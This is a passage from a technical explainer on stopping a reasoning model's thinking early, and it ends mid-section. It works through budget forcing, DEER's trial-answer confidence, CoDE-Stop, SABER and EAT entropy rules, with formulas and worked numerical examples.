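# Stopping long reasoning early by model confidence or token entropy, and the access to the model this requires

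## What is a reasoning trace, and why stop it early?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out long working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers a question. The trace generally improves the answer, but every token (a word or word fragment) takes time to generate and costs the operator money. Much of the trace is often unnecessary, because the model keeps re-deriving and re-checking a right answer it has already reached. Early stopping, or early exit, means ending the trace once the answer looks final.

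Some methods for stopping early interrupt the model, have it write a trial answer, and stop if it gives that answer a high probability. Others track the entropy of the model's next token at the point where the answer would begin, and stop once the entropy settles. Both kinds use probabilities that the model computes as it writes. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) objects that such methods need access to the model's internals and make no use of the text of the reasoning.

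### From prompt to answer

A language model writes one token at a time. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software that runs the model then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Reasoning models work the same way, but they are trained to use a fixed layout: the prompt, a special start-of-thinking token, the working, a special end-of-thinking token, and the answer. The text between the two special tokens is the reasoning trace.

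According to *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025), reasoning traces often exceed 5,000 tokens, while an ordinary model prompted to think step by step writes a few hundred. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes the trace as a series of chunks, separated by words like "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", in which the model restates the problem, tries an approach or verifies a result.

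This layout does not guarantee that the trace ends when the work is done. The end-of-thinking token is an ordinary entry in the vocabulary, and the trace ends when the software picks it. Training has mostly encouraged longer traces. As Wang and colleagues point out, developers treat growing response length as a sign that training is going well, and DeepSeek presented one release of its R1 model partly by citing how many more tokens it used per question than the previous release.

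### Logits, entropy and the KV cache

The raw output of the model at each step is a list of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. The resulting list of probabilities is the next-token distribution, and its entropy measures how spread out it is:

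H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, "7" and "9". Logits of 2.2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, and with natural logarithms the entropy is −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1), or about 0.33. Equal logits give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two tokens. If "7" had all the probability, the entropy would be zero even if "7" were the wrong answer, because the formula doesn't depend on which token is correct.

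Early stopping also depends on the KV cache. To compute the next distribution, the model needs intermediate results (vectors called keys and values) for every earlier token, and serving software stores them in this cache to avoid recomputing them. The software can branch off from the cache in the middle of a trace, let the model write a few tokens, read what it needs, discard those tokens and resume the trace. Such a temporary continuation is called a probe, and a provisional answer written in a probe is a trial answer. Wang and colleagues report that reading a single distribution this way takes about as long as generating one more token, under 0.1 seconds even with 8,000 tokens of context. Without a cache to branch from, the operator has to send the whole text through the model again.

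### The forced exit and the fixed budget

The end-of-thinking token is just a token, so whoever controls the text can insert it. A forced exit inserts it before the model would have, and the model then answers from the trace so far.

The technique goes back to *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned an open 32-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 questions with worked traces. The paper introduced budget forcing, a simple way to control how long the model thinks. When the trace reaches a maximum length, the software appends the end-of-thinking token, optionally with the words "Final Answer:", and the model gives its best current answer. To lengthen a trace, the software suppresses the end-of-thinking token and writes "Wait" in its place. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop; after the inserted "Wait" it recounted and found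 three. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics contest, lengthening raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, or two more problems solved. The gain levelled off at about six suppressions, and suppressing the token too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

The paper also tested telling the model its token limit in the prompt. The model kept to the limit in two of five evaluation runs, and the paper found that it failed in the others because it cannot reliably count tokens. With budget forcing, it kept to the limit in all five.

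A budget of this kind sets the same limit for every question, but some questions lead to much longer traces than others. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, measured the traces of the open model Qwen3-32B on several benchmarks. The traces averaged 932 tokens on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and 4,943 on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). A budget of 1,000 tokens would leave the average arithmetic trace whole, including any redundant part, and cut off the average science trace a fifth of the way through. A budget of 5,000 would leave the average science trace whole but save almost no tokens on the arithmetic.

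Yang and colleagues cut traces to the first 20% of their reasoning steps. On MATH-500, a benchmark of competition problems, 60.8% of the answers that were correct after the full trace were still correct, compared with 35.1% on GPQA Diamond. They conclude from such differences that a fixed exit point is a poor choice and that the decision to stop has to depend on the individual trace.

A fixed budget can save nearly as many tokens as an adaptive rule when it is tuned to the workload. Dong and colleagues compared a learned stopping rule with a fixed budget whose length they had tuned on sample questions from the same workload. Both methods had to ensure, with high confidence, that no more than 5% of questions were ones that full reasoning would have got right but early stopping got wrong. Over 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the fixed budget saved 20.5% of the tokens on average and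 the learned rule 22.7%. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark across academic subjects, the fixed budget saved more on average with all four models. A single budget is crude for mixed workloads, but when the operator can fit one to a known kind of question, an adaptive method has to beat it to be worth the added complexity.

### How early the right answer appears

Comparing short traces with long ones is a bad way to find out whether stopping early is safe. When Muennighoff and colleagues resampled answers until the trace was shorter than a given limit, accuracy was higher for the shorter limits. They explain that short traces tend to be those where the model was on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. Cutting a long trace short does not make it equivalent to a naturally short one. The useful experiments therefore test at which point within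 a single trace the model would already have given the right answer.

Dong and colleagues give a worked case. The question states that the ages of Darrell and Allen are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and it asks for Allen's age in ten years. The correct answer is 109. Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and probes along the way returned these trial answers:

| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
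|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The second half of the trace changed nothing.

Yang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on AIME 2024 with a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They let the model finish, split each trace into chunks at the transition words, and kept the traces with more than five chunks. Then they cut each trace at various points between 20% and 90% of its chunks, made the model answer, and checked the result. About 75% of the samples gave a correct answer from some shortened trace, and 36.7% did so from less than half of the original. The model solved a few problems only when it stopped early. These figures are somewhat generous, because a sample counts if any one of its cuts gives a correct answer, so each gets several chances, and the experiment drew only one answer per cut.

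Wang and colleagues removed most of that luck. After every paragraph of the trace, they forced the model to stop reasoning and sampled 128 separate answers. The share of correct answers estimates Pass@1, the chance that a single answer from that point is right. The data they released took more than 20,000 GPU hours to produce. On the questions they plot, Pass@1 starts near zero, passes through a stretch where the model is right some of the time, and then stays at or near 100% while the trace goes on. On some questions it levels off within the first 10–20% of the token budget. Other questions, many of them in GPQA Diamond, never reach a high Pass@1.

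Belkhiter and colleagues forced an answer after every step of traces from three open models and found that the first correct answer came, on average, a third of the way through. They measured this on the training splits of their benchmarks, which the models may have seen before. They also included only traces that produced a correct answer, so the average leaves out problems the models failed to solve.

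Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, located the first step containing the correct answer in traces from three models on MATH-500. In more than half of the samples, the model continued reasoning after that step. In one example, it reached the answer after 500 tokens and generated another 452 before ending the trace. Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the three, was not substantially better in this respect than a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters.

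A model's forced answer can be correct before it settles. Dong and colleagues cite a result by Liu and Wang that on mathematics benchmarks the forced answer typically stops changing only after about 60% of the steps. The one-third figure for the first correct answer comes from different models and data, so subtracting it from 60% gives at best a rough estimate of the gap. After first being correct, the forced answer may become wrong and then correct again, and sometimes it stays wrong.

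### What a running system cannot see

All of these measurements depend on knowing the correct answer. The researchers searched each finished trace for the earliest point that produced that answer and called everything after it redundant. A service answering a user's question doesn't know the correct answer. In the ages example, its operator would see the trial answers 99, 99, 112, 119 and 109 in turn, with nothing to show that the last is the one to keep. The early 99 is plausible because it is Allen's present age, without the ten years added. A rule that stopped as soon as two consecutive trial answers agreed would have returned 99 after 128 tokens.

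Hindsight is still useful as a benchmark. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, define a hindsight oracle that tries twelve budgets from 512 to 32,768 tokens and, for each question, takes the smallest that gives the correct answer. They applied it to five open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 4 E4B. In all five, the oracle was more accurate than full reasoning and used fewer tokens. On mathematics and science questions, it raised accuracy from 82.4% to 89.4% for gpt-oss-20b and from 60.4% to 70.3% for Gemma 4 E4B. Part of that gain comes from questions on which further reasoning overturns a correct answer, and part probably comes from the oracle picking the best of twelve attempts, some of which succeed by chance. No real method could achieve the whole gain, so the oracle gives an upper bound.

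### The four parts of a stopping method

What a real method needs is some observable quantity that can stand in for the answer key. Nguyen and colleagues give a general scheme into which the methods fit. It has four parts:

- a **checkpoint**, which fixes where in the trace the method looks, for instance at every paragraph break;
- a **signal**, the quantity that the method computes there as evidence that the trace is sufficient;
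- a **stopping rule**, which turns the signal into a decision to stop or go on;
- a **forced exit**, which closes the trace and draws out the final answer.

The parts run in a loop. After each new token, the software tests whether the trace has reached a checkpoint. If it has, the software computes the signal, using a probe if the signal requires one, and applies the rule. If the rule's stopping condition is met, the software inserts the end-of-thinking token and the model writes its answer. Otherwise, the software discards any probe and the model continues the trace. If the condition is never met, the model ends the trace itself.

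The forced exit is much the same everywhere. The methods differ in the other three parts, shown here for the fixed budget, for the confidence method of Yang and colleagues (DEER), for the entropy method of Wang and colleagues (EAT) and for the text-based method of Belkhiter and colleagues (TRACES):

| Method | Checkpoint | Signal | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | a set number of tokens | none | always stop |
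| DEER | words such as "Wait" | average probability of the tokens in a trial answer | stop above a threshold |
| EAT | paragraph breaks | entropy of the next token after a forced end-of-thinking token | stop when recent values barely vary |
| TRACES | paragraph breaks | types of reasoning step in the text so far | stop when steps that build the answer give way to steps that check it |

The choice of checkpoint also affects total token use, since each probe adds tokens. In the ages example, a method that probed at every checkpoint and stopped at 768 tokens would have used 28 extra tokens on six probes, which is negligible because the trial answer was a three-digit number at most. Nguyen and colleagues note that when the answer is a computer program, a complete trial answer can run to thousands of tokens, and a method that asks for one at every checkpoint can use up the tokens it was meant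 to save.

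## How does confidence in a trial answer decide when to stop?

An operator without the answer key can still read the probability the model gives to the answer it would produce if it stopped now. DEER, the method of Yang and colleagues, ends the reasoning trace when that probability is high. Later methods also track how the probability changes over the trace, or check whether it stays high after the model is told its reasoning is wrong.

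### One cycle of DEER

While the model writes its trace, the software watches for a transition word, usually "Wait". When one appears, the cycle runs as follows:

1. The software replaces the word with a prompt for an answer: the heading "Final Answer", the words "The final answer is", and the opening of a LaTeX box, `\boxed{`.
2. The model fills in the box with its trial answer.
3. The software averages the probabilities of the tokens in the trial answer. This average is the confidence.
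4. If the confidence is above a threshold, the software forces the exit. Otherwise it restores the transition word, and the model reasons on until the next one.

The box marks where the answer starts and ends. Without it, the average would also include filler words, which are easy to predict and would raise the confidence.

In one DEER example, the model had to express the sum of 1/(j+k)³ over all positive j and k in terms of p = Σ1/k² and q = Σ1/k³. The answer is p − q. Without early stopping, the model wrote more than 5,000 tokens. It tried several other approaches, got a conflicting result and had to work out which result was right. DEER stopped it at the first "Wait", after 1,037 tokens, with the correct answer.

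Step 4 works only if the end-of-thinking token ends the trace, which it did not do reliably with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. Yang and colleagues found that this model writes the token more than once in its own traces, so an inserted one is a weak signal to stop. They suspect this is because of how training rewarded the format of the model's output.

### Two ways of averaging

In the first version of DEER, from April 2025, the confidence is an arithmetic mean:

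C = (1/n) Σᵢ maxᵥ pᵢ(v)

Here n is the number of tokens in the trial answer, and pᵢ(v) is the probability the model gives to token v at position i. The formula takes the largest probability at each position. In these experiments, that was the probability of the token the model wrote, because the model always wrote its most probable token.

A published summary of the version that Yang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, gives the geometric mean instead:

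C = (Πᵢ maxᵥ pᵢ(v))^(1/n)

The product inside the brackets is the probability of the whole trial answer, and the n-th root corrects for its length. In their EAT paper, Wang and colleagues also describe DEER's score as a geometric mean, which is true of the later version but not the first.

Take a trial answer of four tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 and 0.99. The arithmetic mean is 3.57/4, or 0.893. The geometric mean is the fourth root of 0.582, or 0.874. Both are below 0.95, so DEER would let the model go on reasoning in either case. The choice matters more for longer answers. The table gives the lowest probability that one token can have if the confidence is to reach 0.95 and the model is certain of all the others:

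| Tokens in the trial answer | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

With the arithmetic mean, an answer of 20 tokens can pass the threshold however unsure the model is about one of them, even if that token is the digit that decides whether the answer is right. The geometric mean is stricter but has the same weakness in longer answers. A program of 100 tokens could pass with one token at a probability of 0.006. Yang and colleagues encountered this problem on programming tasks. Much of a program is boilerplate, such as a closing return statement, which the model predicts with near certainty, so the average hides the few tokens where the model was choosing between alternatives. They suggested testing only the key tokens against the threshold.

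The formula first changed for the Qwen3 series, which tends to be over-confident according to the instructions for the released *DEER* code (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025). The code uses the geometric mean for these models and keeps the original method for most others. A Qwen3 model must also produce the end-of-thinking token itself after the trial answer, or the trace continues.

The code sets the threshold at 0.95 in both cases. In the first version's tests on MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter model, thresholds from 0.94 to 0.97 gave similar results. At 0.90 the model stopped too soon, which lowered accuracy and shortened the reasoning only a little more. At 1.0 it reasoned for longer and also lost accuracy. The summary of the conference version gives a wider stable range, 0.9 to 0.97. The geometric mean may account for part of the difference, since it is never higher than the arithmetic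 mean, so the same threshold is harder to pass.

The wording of the probe also affects the confidence, especially in small models. A variant called DEER-Pro therefore runs several differently worded probes in parallel. It averages their confidences and subtracts the mean absolute deviation (their average distance from that average) to get a calibrated confidence. For example, probes with confidences of 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.86 have an average of 0.95 and a mean absolute deviation of 0.045, so the calibrated confidence is 0.905 and the model keeps reasoning.

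All of this assumes that the question has a definite answer. Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Is Thinking Enough?* that open-ended questions give the software nothing to extract and average.

### Where to place the checkpoints

Each checkpoint gives the confidence another chance to cross the threshold, so the transition word that marks checkpoints affects how early the model stops. Yang and colleagues compared "Wait" with "Alternatively" on a 14-billion-parameter model. Cutting traces at "Alternatively" gave an average of 10 chunks instead of 34, each about 3.5 times as long. With "Alternatively", DEER stopped 75% of the traces early, compared with 89% for "Wait". It saved fewer tokens but answered more questions correctly. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the longer chunks, which let each trial answer follow a more complete piece of reasoning.

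A method tied to particular words works poorly with a model that seldom writes them, so the conference version of DEER offers an alternative. It splits the trace at paragraph breaks and computes the entropy of the first token of each new paragraph. Low entropy indicates that the model is carrying out a plan, while high entropy indicates several possible continuations, so DEER treats high-entropy points as checkpoints. DEER uses the entropy only to choose when to run a probe, and whether it stops still depends on the confidence in the trial answer.

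### Running the probe beside the reasoning

In the simple form of DEER, the model pauses its reasoning to write each trial answer. To avoid this delay, Yang and colleagues designed branch-parallel decoding, in which the model writes the trial answer and the next part of the trace at the same time.

At a transition word, the software splits the text into two branches. One continues the reasoning ("Wait, that seems too straightforward"), and the other starts the trial answer ("Final Answer"). The software stores both in a single sequence, and each pass through the model adds a token to each branch. A modified attention mask lets each token draw on the shared text before the split and on its own branch, but not on the other branch. Both branches also number their positions from the split, so the model processes each as an ordinary continuation of the shared text. When the trial answer is complete,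 the software computes the confidence and deletes the cached keys and values of the branch it no longer needs.

Running the probes in parallel saves time but not computation. The model still generates every token of every probe, and if the confidence passes the threshold, the reasoning it wrote in the meantime is discarded. At the conference, Yang and colleagues reported that the parallel form is faster than plain DEER. Speed also depends heavily on how the software schedules the probes. When Xiang and colleagues ran DEER on batches of questions, it shortened the output but took longer than full reasoning. They attribute the slowdown to the software waiting for every question in the batch to finish generating before evaluating any of them.

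### Following confidence over the trace

DEER uses the confidence at one checkpoint at a time and has no rule for stopping a trace that never reaches high confidence, so such a trace runs until the model stops or hits the token limit. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) studies how confidence develops across whole traces and introduces CoDE-Stop, which also stops unpromising traces.

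The first experiments ran Qwen3-4B on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. Confidence rose quickly and stayed high long before the end in traces that led to a correct answer, but kept fluctuating in traces that led to a wrong one. Wrong traces averaged more than 25,000 tokens and correct ones 12,000, so a large share of the computation went to questions the model got wrong. The same patterns appeared with two other models and on easier benchmarks.

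CoDE-Stop measures confidence at each "Wait", as DEER does, and stops if either of two conditions holds. The first is that confidence reaches a threshold, which rises from 0.90 to 0.95. In the published settings, the threshold is 0.95, the same as DEER's, from the second "Wait" onwards.

The other condition concerns a degeneration score, which adds up signs of instability. Checkpoint i counts as unstable if

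2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ < 0.55

where cᵢ is the confidence at that checkpoint and cᵢ₋₁ the confidence at the one before. The left side equals cᵢ plus the latest change, which amounts to a forecast of the next value if the trend continues. A confidence that stays at 0.60 does not count as unstable. A fall from 0.80 to 0.65 does, because the forecast is 0.50. A rise from 0.40 to 0.50 does not, because the forecast is 0.60, so the rule tolerates low confidence as long as it is improving.

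The score at checkpoint k is the weighted sum of the unstable checkpoints so far:

Dₖ = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ = ln(Tₖ/Tᵢ) + 1

Here vᵢ is 1 for an unstable checkpoint and 0 otherwise, and Tᵢ is the number of tokens generated up to checkpoint i. The newest checkpoint has a weight of 1, and the weight of an earlier one grows as the trace gets longer. If the checkpoints at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens are both unstable, the score at the second is (ln 2 + 1) + 1, or about 2.7. The limit for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 is 2, so the software would stop the trace there and ask for the final answer.

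The limit has to suit both the model and the kind of question. Hosseini and colleagues tuned it on 40 contest problems and scaled it by the average number of checkpoints per trace on each benchmark. On the AIME problems, this gives 5.3 for Qwen3-4B, which averages about 14 checkpoints per trace, and 90.7 for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which averages about 99. On GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, the limit for Qwen3-4B is 0.9. Since a single unstable checkpoint scores at least 1, the rule there stops at the first one. An operator who doesn't know what kind of question is coming can't scale the limit this way, and a fixed budget has the same problem.

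Much of the score's benefit comes from length. When Hosseini and colleagues removed the effect of length by normalising the weights to sum to one, the method saved almost no tokens. Length doesn't explain all of the benefit, though, because CoDE-Stop also used fewer tokens on wrong traces than DEER with a simple cap of 40 checkpoints, at the same accuracy. Compared with plain DEER, CoDE-Stop saves somewhat more tokens but gets slightly fewer questions right.

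They also compared the 50 AIME traces with the highest degeneration scores with the 50 lowest. The high-scoring traces were less often correct, repeated the same phrases more and switched more often between trial answers. In one, the model had to find the greatest four-digit number N that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1, divide it by 1,000, and add the quotient and the remainder. The model used its entire limit of 32,768 tokens, wrote "let me check if there" 239 times and kept returning to N = 5694. That N is correct, and the model only had to add 5 and 694. A high degeneration score can therefore mean that the model is stuck after essentially solving the problem, in which case a forced exit could turn a failure into a correct answer.

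### Putting confidence under pressure

A model can also be highly confident in an answer that it would drop if prompted once to reconsider. *SABER* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is built around a test for this. At each "Wait", the software opens two branches. One contains a neutral prompt to summarise and give the answer. The other begins "I think my previous reasoning was incorrect" and asks for the corrected answer, although nothing has shown the reasoning to be wrong. The model writes four answers of at most ten tokens in each branch.

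The software then computes semantic consistency and confidence stability. Semantic consistency is the overlap between the two sets of answers, counting repeats. If the neutral branch gives 109 four times and the other gives 109 three times and 119 once, the overlap is 3/5. Confidence stability is exp(−3d), where d is the difference between the average confidences of the two branches. It is 1 if they are equal and 0.74 if they differ by 0.1. The stability score is a weighted average of the two quantities, with a weight α on consistency of 0.3 or 0.7, depending on the model and benchmark. The model stops when the score exceeds 0.95, or 0.90 for one model.

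With these settings, the two branches must give exactly the same set of answers. Each branch has four answers, so the highest overlap short of a perfect match is 3/5, and even with equal confidences this gives a stability score of at most 0.88, which is too low to pass. For the Qwen3 models, the average confidences must also differ by less than about 0.06 when α is 0.7, or 0.025 when it is 0.3. The formula uses the difference between the confidences but not their level, so two branches at 0.6 pass as easily as two at 0.99. Two branches that each split evenly between 109 and 119 count as a perfect match.

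On OlympiadBench, Cheng and colleagues found that the two branches agreed more and more as correct traces progressed. In traces that ended in wrong answers, the branches kept disagreeing and differing in confidence until late in the reasoning. On one arithmetic problem, the neutral branch gave the same answer nearly every time from early on, but answers after the challenge still varied, so the trace continued until both branches settled on the correct answer. On MATH-500, a version that stopped on confidence alone, without the challenge, had a worse trade-off between accuracy and token use at almost every threshold.

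The main comparison with DEER probably makes SABER look better than it is, because Cheng and colleagues tried several values of α and reported results for the most accurate one on each benchmark. They tested only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Four alternative wordings of the challenge prompt came within two percentage points of the original in average accuracy.

### Does the probability track correctness?

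Confidence is the probability of the answer's tokens given the question and everything the model has written so far. If the trace already contains "so Allen is 99", the model can give "99" a probability near 1 by copying it. In the ages problem from Dong and colleagues, the trial answer after 128 tokens was 99, which was wrong. DEER would have returned it if its confidence had been above 0.95 at a "Wait". Confidence therefore directly measures how strongly the model favors an answer given its reasoning so far. It tracks correctness only to the extent that correct reasoning makes the model more confident, or confident sooner, than wrong reasoning does.

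Confidence in a trial answer partly reflects whether the reasoning is sound, but less so late in a trace. Yang and colleagues observed lower confidence after incomplete or flawed reasoning. In the traces that Hosseini and colleagues examined, confidence differed clearly between right and wrong answers in the early steps, but average confidence rose over time even in traces that ended in a wrong answer, and the two groups overlapped at late checkpoints. Selection may explain some of the overlap, since only unfinished traces remain at a late checkpoint and these tend to be the harder cases. But Xiang and colleagues cite a result by Mei and colleagues that reasoning models are over-confident, particularly when wrong, and become more so as they reason for longer. Under a rule like DEER's, a wrong trace therefore has more and more chances to pass the same threshold, and a pass at the thirtieth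 checkpoint is weaker evidence that the answer is right than a pass at the third.

A stopping rule can tolerate some confident wrong answers. Stopping on one lowers accuracy only if the model would have corrected it by reasoning further. Otherwise, stopping early just saves tokens, which is why CoDE-Stop can abandon unstable traces with little loss of accuracy. A single confidence value cannot distinguish the wrong answers a model would have corrected from those it would have kept.

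Xiang and colleagues tested how much confidence contributes to the Qwen3 version of DEER, in which the model must also produce the end-of-thinking token after its trial answer. They compared the full rule with each of its halves on MATH-500. Using confidence alone was the least accurate of the three versions. Stopping whenever the model followed its trial answer with the end-of-thinking token, regardless of confidence, was more accurate. They explain that training has taught the model to write this token when an answer is ready, so its appearance reflects a judgement about the answer that the token probabilities don't capture. This half of the rule requires no access to probabilities, so an operator can apply it by inserting the probe and reading the next token of the output.

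## What does the entropy after a forced end-of-thinking token measure?

A trial answer takes time to write, and averaging over its tokens can hide the one that matters. Wang and colleagues instead use EAT (Entropy After the end-of-thinking token), the entropy of the next-token distribution at the point where the reply would begin. Their method ends the trace once this entropy stops changing from one paragraph to the next. They present a good deal of evidence that this single position is often informative enough, but only a partial explanation of why and no proof.

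### One reading per paragraph

After each paragraph of the trace, the software takes a reading:

1. The software appends the end-of-thinking token to the text so far.
2. The model computes the next-token distribution.
3. The software calculates the entropy of that distribution and deletes the end-of-thinking token.
4. The model writes the next paragraph.

In symbols, the reading after paragraph n is

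EATₙ = H(next token | question, r₁, …, rₙ, end-of-thinking token)

where r₁ to rₙ are the paragraphs so far and H is the entropy. The model writes nothing during the probe, so the same trace always gives the same value. The more direct way to measure uncertainty is to have the model write K separate answers at a checkpoint and count how many of them differ. Wang and colleagues tried this as well. It worked only with at least 16 answers per checkpoint, because the count can never exceed K and a small sample makes the model look more settled than it is.

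For the plotted curves, the software also adds a line break after the end-of-thinking token. Models trained on the fixed layout nearly always write one there, so without this step the entropy would probably be close to zero whatever the trace contained.

### Entropy as information gained

Wang and colleagues interpret EAT as a measure of the information that the reasoning has added. Let H₀ be the entropy when the end-of-thinking token follows the question directly, with no reasoning in between. The gain after n paragraphs is then

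gainₙ = H₀ − EATₙ

If the entropy is 2.0 before any reasoning and 0.3 after the fifth paragraph, the gain is 1.7. H₀ doesn't depend on the trace, so when EAT falls, the gain rises by the same amount, and when EAT levels off, so does the gain. The software therefore never has to compute H₀.

This reading motivates the method but does not guarantee that EAT will fall as reasoning continues. In information theory, a single observation can increase uncertainty, although observations never increase it when averaged over all possible outcomes. A paragraph in which the model discovers its own mistake may therefore raise EAT even though it improves the reasoning. The guarantee for the average also requires the distribution before the observation to equal the average of the distributions after it, and language models need not satisfy this condition. In the ages problem from Dong and colleagues, Qwen3-32B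 answered 99 with no reasoning and 109 after 512 tokens. If a model is sure of a wrong immediate answer, EAT starts low, and good reasoning has to raise it before lowering it.

On the questions that Wang and colleagues plot, the entropy after a forced end-of-thinking token starts high, falls somewhat jaggedly, and flattens at about the point where Pass@1 does. Wang and colleagues also marked by hand where the model stated an answer in one trace. The entropy at those points fell more smoothly than the full series, which suggests that some of the noise comes from interrupting the model in the middle of a step. Entropy measured at the same paragraph breaks without the end-of-thinking token was much noisier and had no clear relation to Pass@1.

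### The stopping rule

The rule assumes diminishing returns: reasoning is worth continuing while uncertainty falls, and should stop once uncertainty is stable. To detect stability, the software keeps two exponential moving averages, which are running averages that give recent values the most weight. One estimates the mean of EAT and the other its variance. After each reading it updates them in this order:

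Mₙ = (1 − α)Mₙ₋₁ + α·EATₙ

Vₙ = (1 − α)Vₙ₋₁ + α(EATₙ − Mₙ)²

Both start at zero. The parameter α sets how fast old readings fade, and V reflects roughly the last 1/α of them, or five paragraphs at the recommended value of about 0.2. Because V starts at zero, it is too small at first, and the software corrects for this:

V′ₙ = Vₙ / (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)

With α at 0.2, the divisor is 0.2 after the first paragraph, 0.36 after the second and 0.89 after the tenth, so the correction soon has little effect. If V′ is below a threshold δ, the software forces the exit and the model writes its answer. The trace also ends if the model produces the end-of-thinking token itself or reaches a token limit.

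Here is the rule at work on an invented series of readings, with α at 0.2 and δ at 0.2:

| Paragraph | EAT | M | (EAT − M)² | V | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 1.440 | 0.288 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.314 | 0.293 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 0.61 | 0.473 | 0.329 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.008 | 0.265 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.023 | 0.217 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.015 | 0.176 | 0.24 |
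| 7 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.009 | 0.143 | 0.18 |

In the second paragraph, M becomes 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.44. The entropy of 1.00 is 0.56 above M, and the square of that difference is 0.314. V becomes 0.8 × 0.288 + 0.2 × 0.314 = 0.293, and dividing by 0.36 gives 0.81. The entropy reaches 0.40 in the fifth paragraph and stays there, and the rule stops the trace after the seventh.

A threshold of 0.2 is very loose and keeps the example short. With the threshold of 0.001 that Wang and colleagues used in one experiment, the entropy would have to stay at 0.40 until the thirtieth paragraph. V can fall by at most a fifth per paragraph, so early swings in entropy affect it for a long time. A strict threshold therefore delays stopping even when the model has clearly settled.

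### Steady entropy versus low entropy

The rule does not require entropy to reach a fixed level. If a model gives "7" and "9" a probability of 0.5 each after every paragraph, EAT stays at 0.69, and with a threshold of 0.001 the rule stops the trace after paragraph 27. If EAT instead alternates between 0 and 0.2, the model is far more certain on average, but V′ hovers around 0.008, above the threshold, so the rule never stops the trace. DEER, with its confidence threshold of 0.95, would stop the second trace at the first checkpoint with zero entropy and would never stop the first.

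One good reason to wait for stable entropy rather than low entropy is that some of the entropy in a reply comes from wording. A model that has solved the problem may still split its probability between "1/2" and "0.5", which begin with different tokens. A rule that required low entropy would have to allow for this leftover entropy, which probably varies by model and question, whereas a constant leftover adds nothing to the variance. But a stability rule cannot distinguish a model split between two ways of writing the same answer from one split between two different answers.

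The level does matter near the start of a trace, because of a detail in the published algorithm. It corrects V for the zero start but leaves M uncorrected, so at first M lies well below the readings and even a constant entropy produces large deviations. For a constant reading E, the updates reduce to

V′ₙ = E²(1 − α)ⁿ⁺¹

so a high constant value takes longer to pass than a low one. With α at 0.2 and δ at 0.001:

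| Constant EAT | Paragraph at which the rule stops |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 22 |
| 0.69 | 27 |

The delay is long compared with some traces. In one that Wang and colleagues show, an 8-billion-parameter model asked for the first seven digits of pi reaches the answer in the first paragraph but continues for about twenty. At this threshold, the rule could have stopped the model by paragraph ten only if EAT had been at or below about 0.11 from the start.

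The uncorrected mean also distorts individual steps. In the fourth row of the worked series, the entropy drops from 1.30 to 0.50, but the squared deviation is only 0.008 because M is too low and happens to be close to the new reading. With a corrected mean of 1.00, the deviation would be −0.50. However, correcting the mean would cause a worse problem. After the first reading, the corrected mean would equal that reading, the variance would be zero, and the rule would stop every trace after one paragraph. The uncorrected mean prevents this, whether or not Wang and colleagues intended it.

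The threshold δ sets the balance between token use and accuracy. A smaller δ requires the entropy to be steadier before reasoning stops, so it allows more reasoning. With the same δ, easy questions still get less reasoning because their entropy settles sooner. The value of δ is hard to interpret because a variance of 0.001 corresponds to no particular error rate, whereas a confidence of 0.95 at least resembles a chance of being right. Wang and colleagues tried 40 values, each differing from the next by a factor of two. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same first author, found that the threshold needed for a given error rate varies greatly between signals, and instead chose the threshold using questions with known answers. An outside comparison, *interwhen* (2026), tried eight values from 0.2 down to 0.0001, and even the best often saved almost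 no tokens if accuracy was to be maintained.

### Why one token can stand for a whole answer

The explanation that Wang and colleagues suggest rests on the chain rule for entropy. If the answer consists of tokens A₁ to A_N, its total entropy is a sum:

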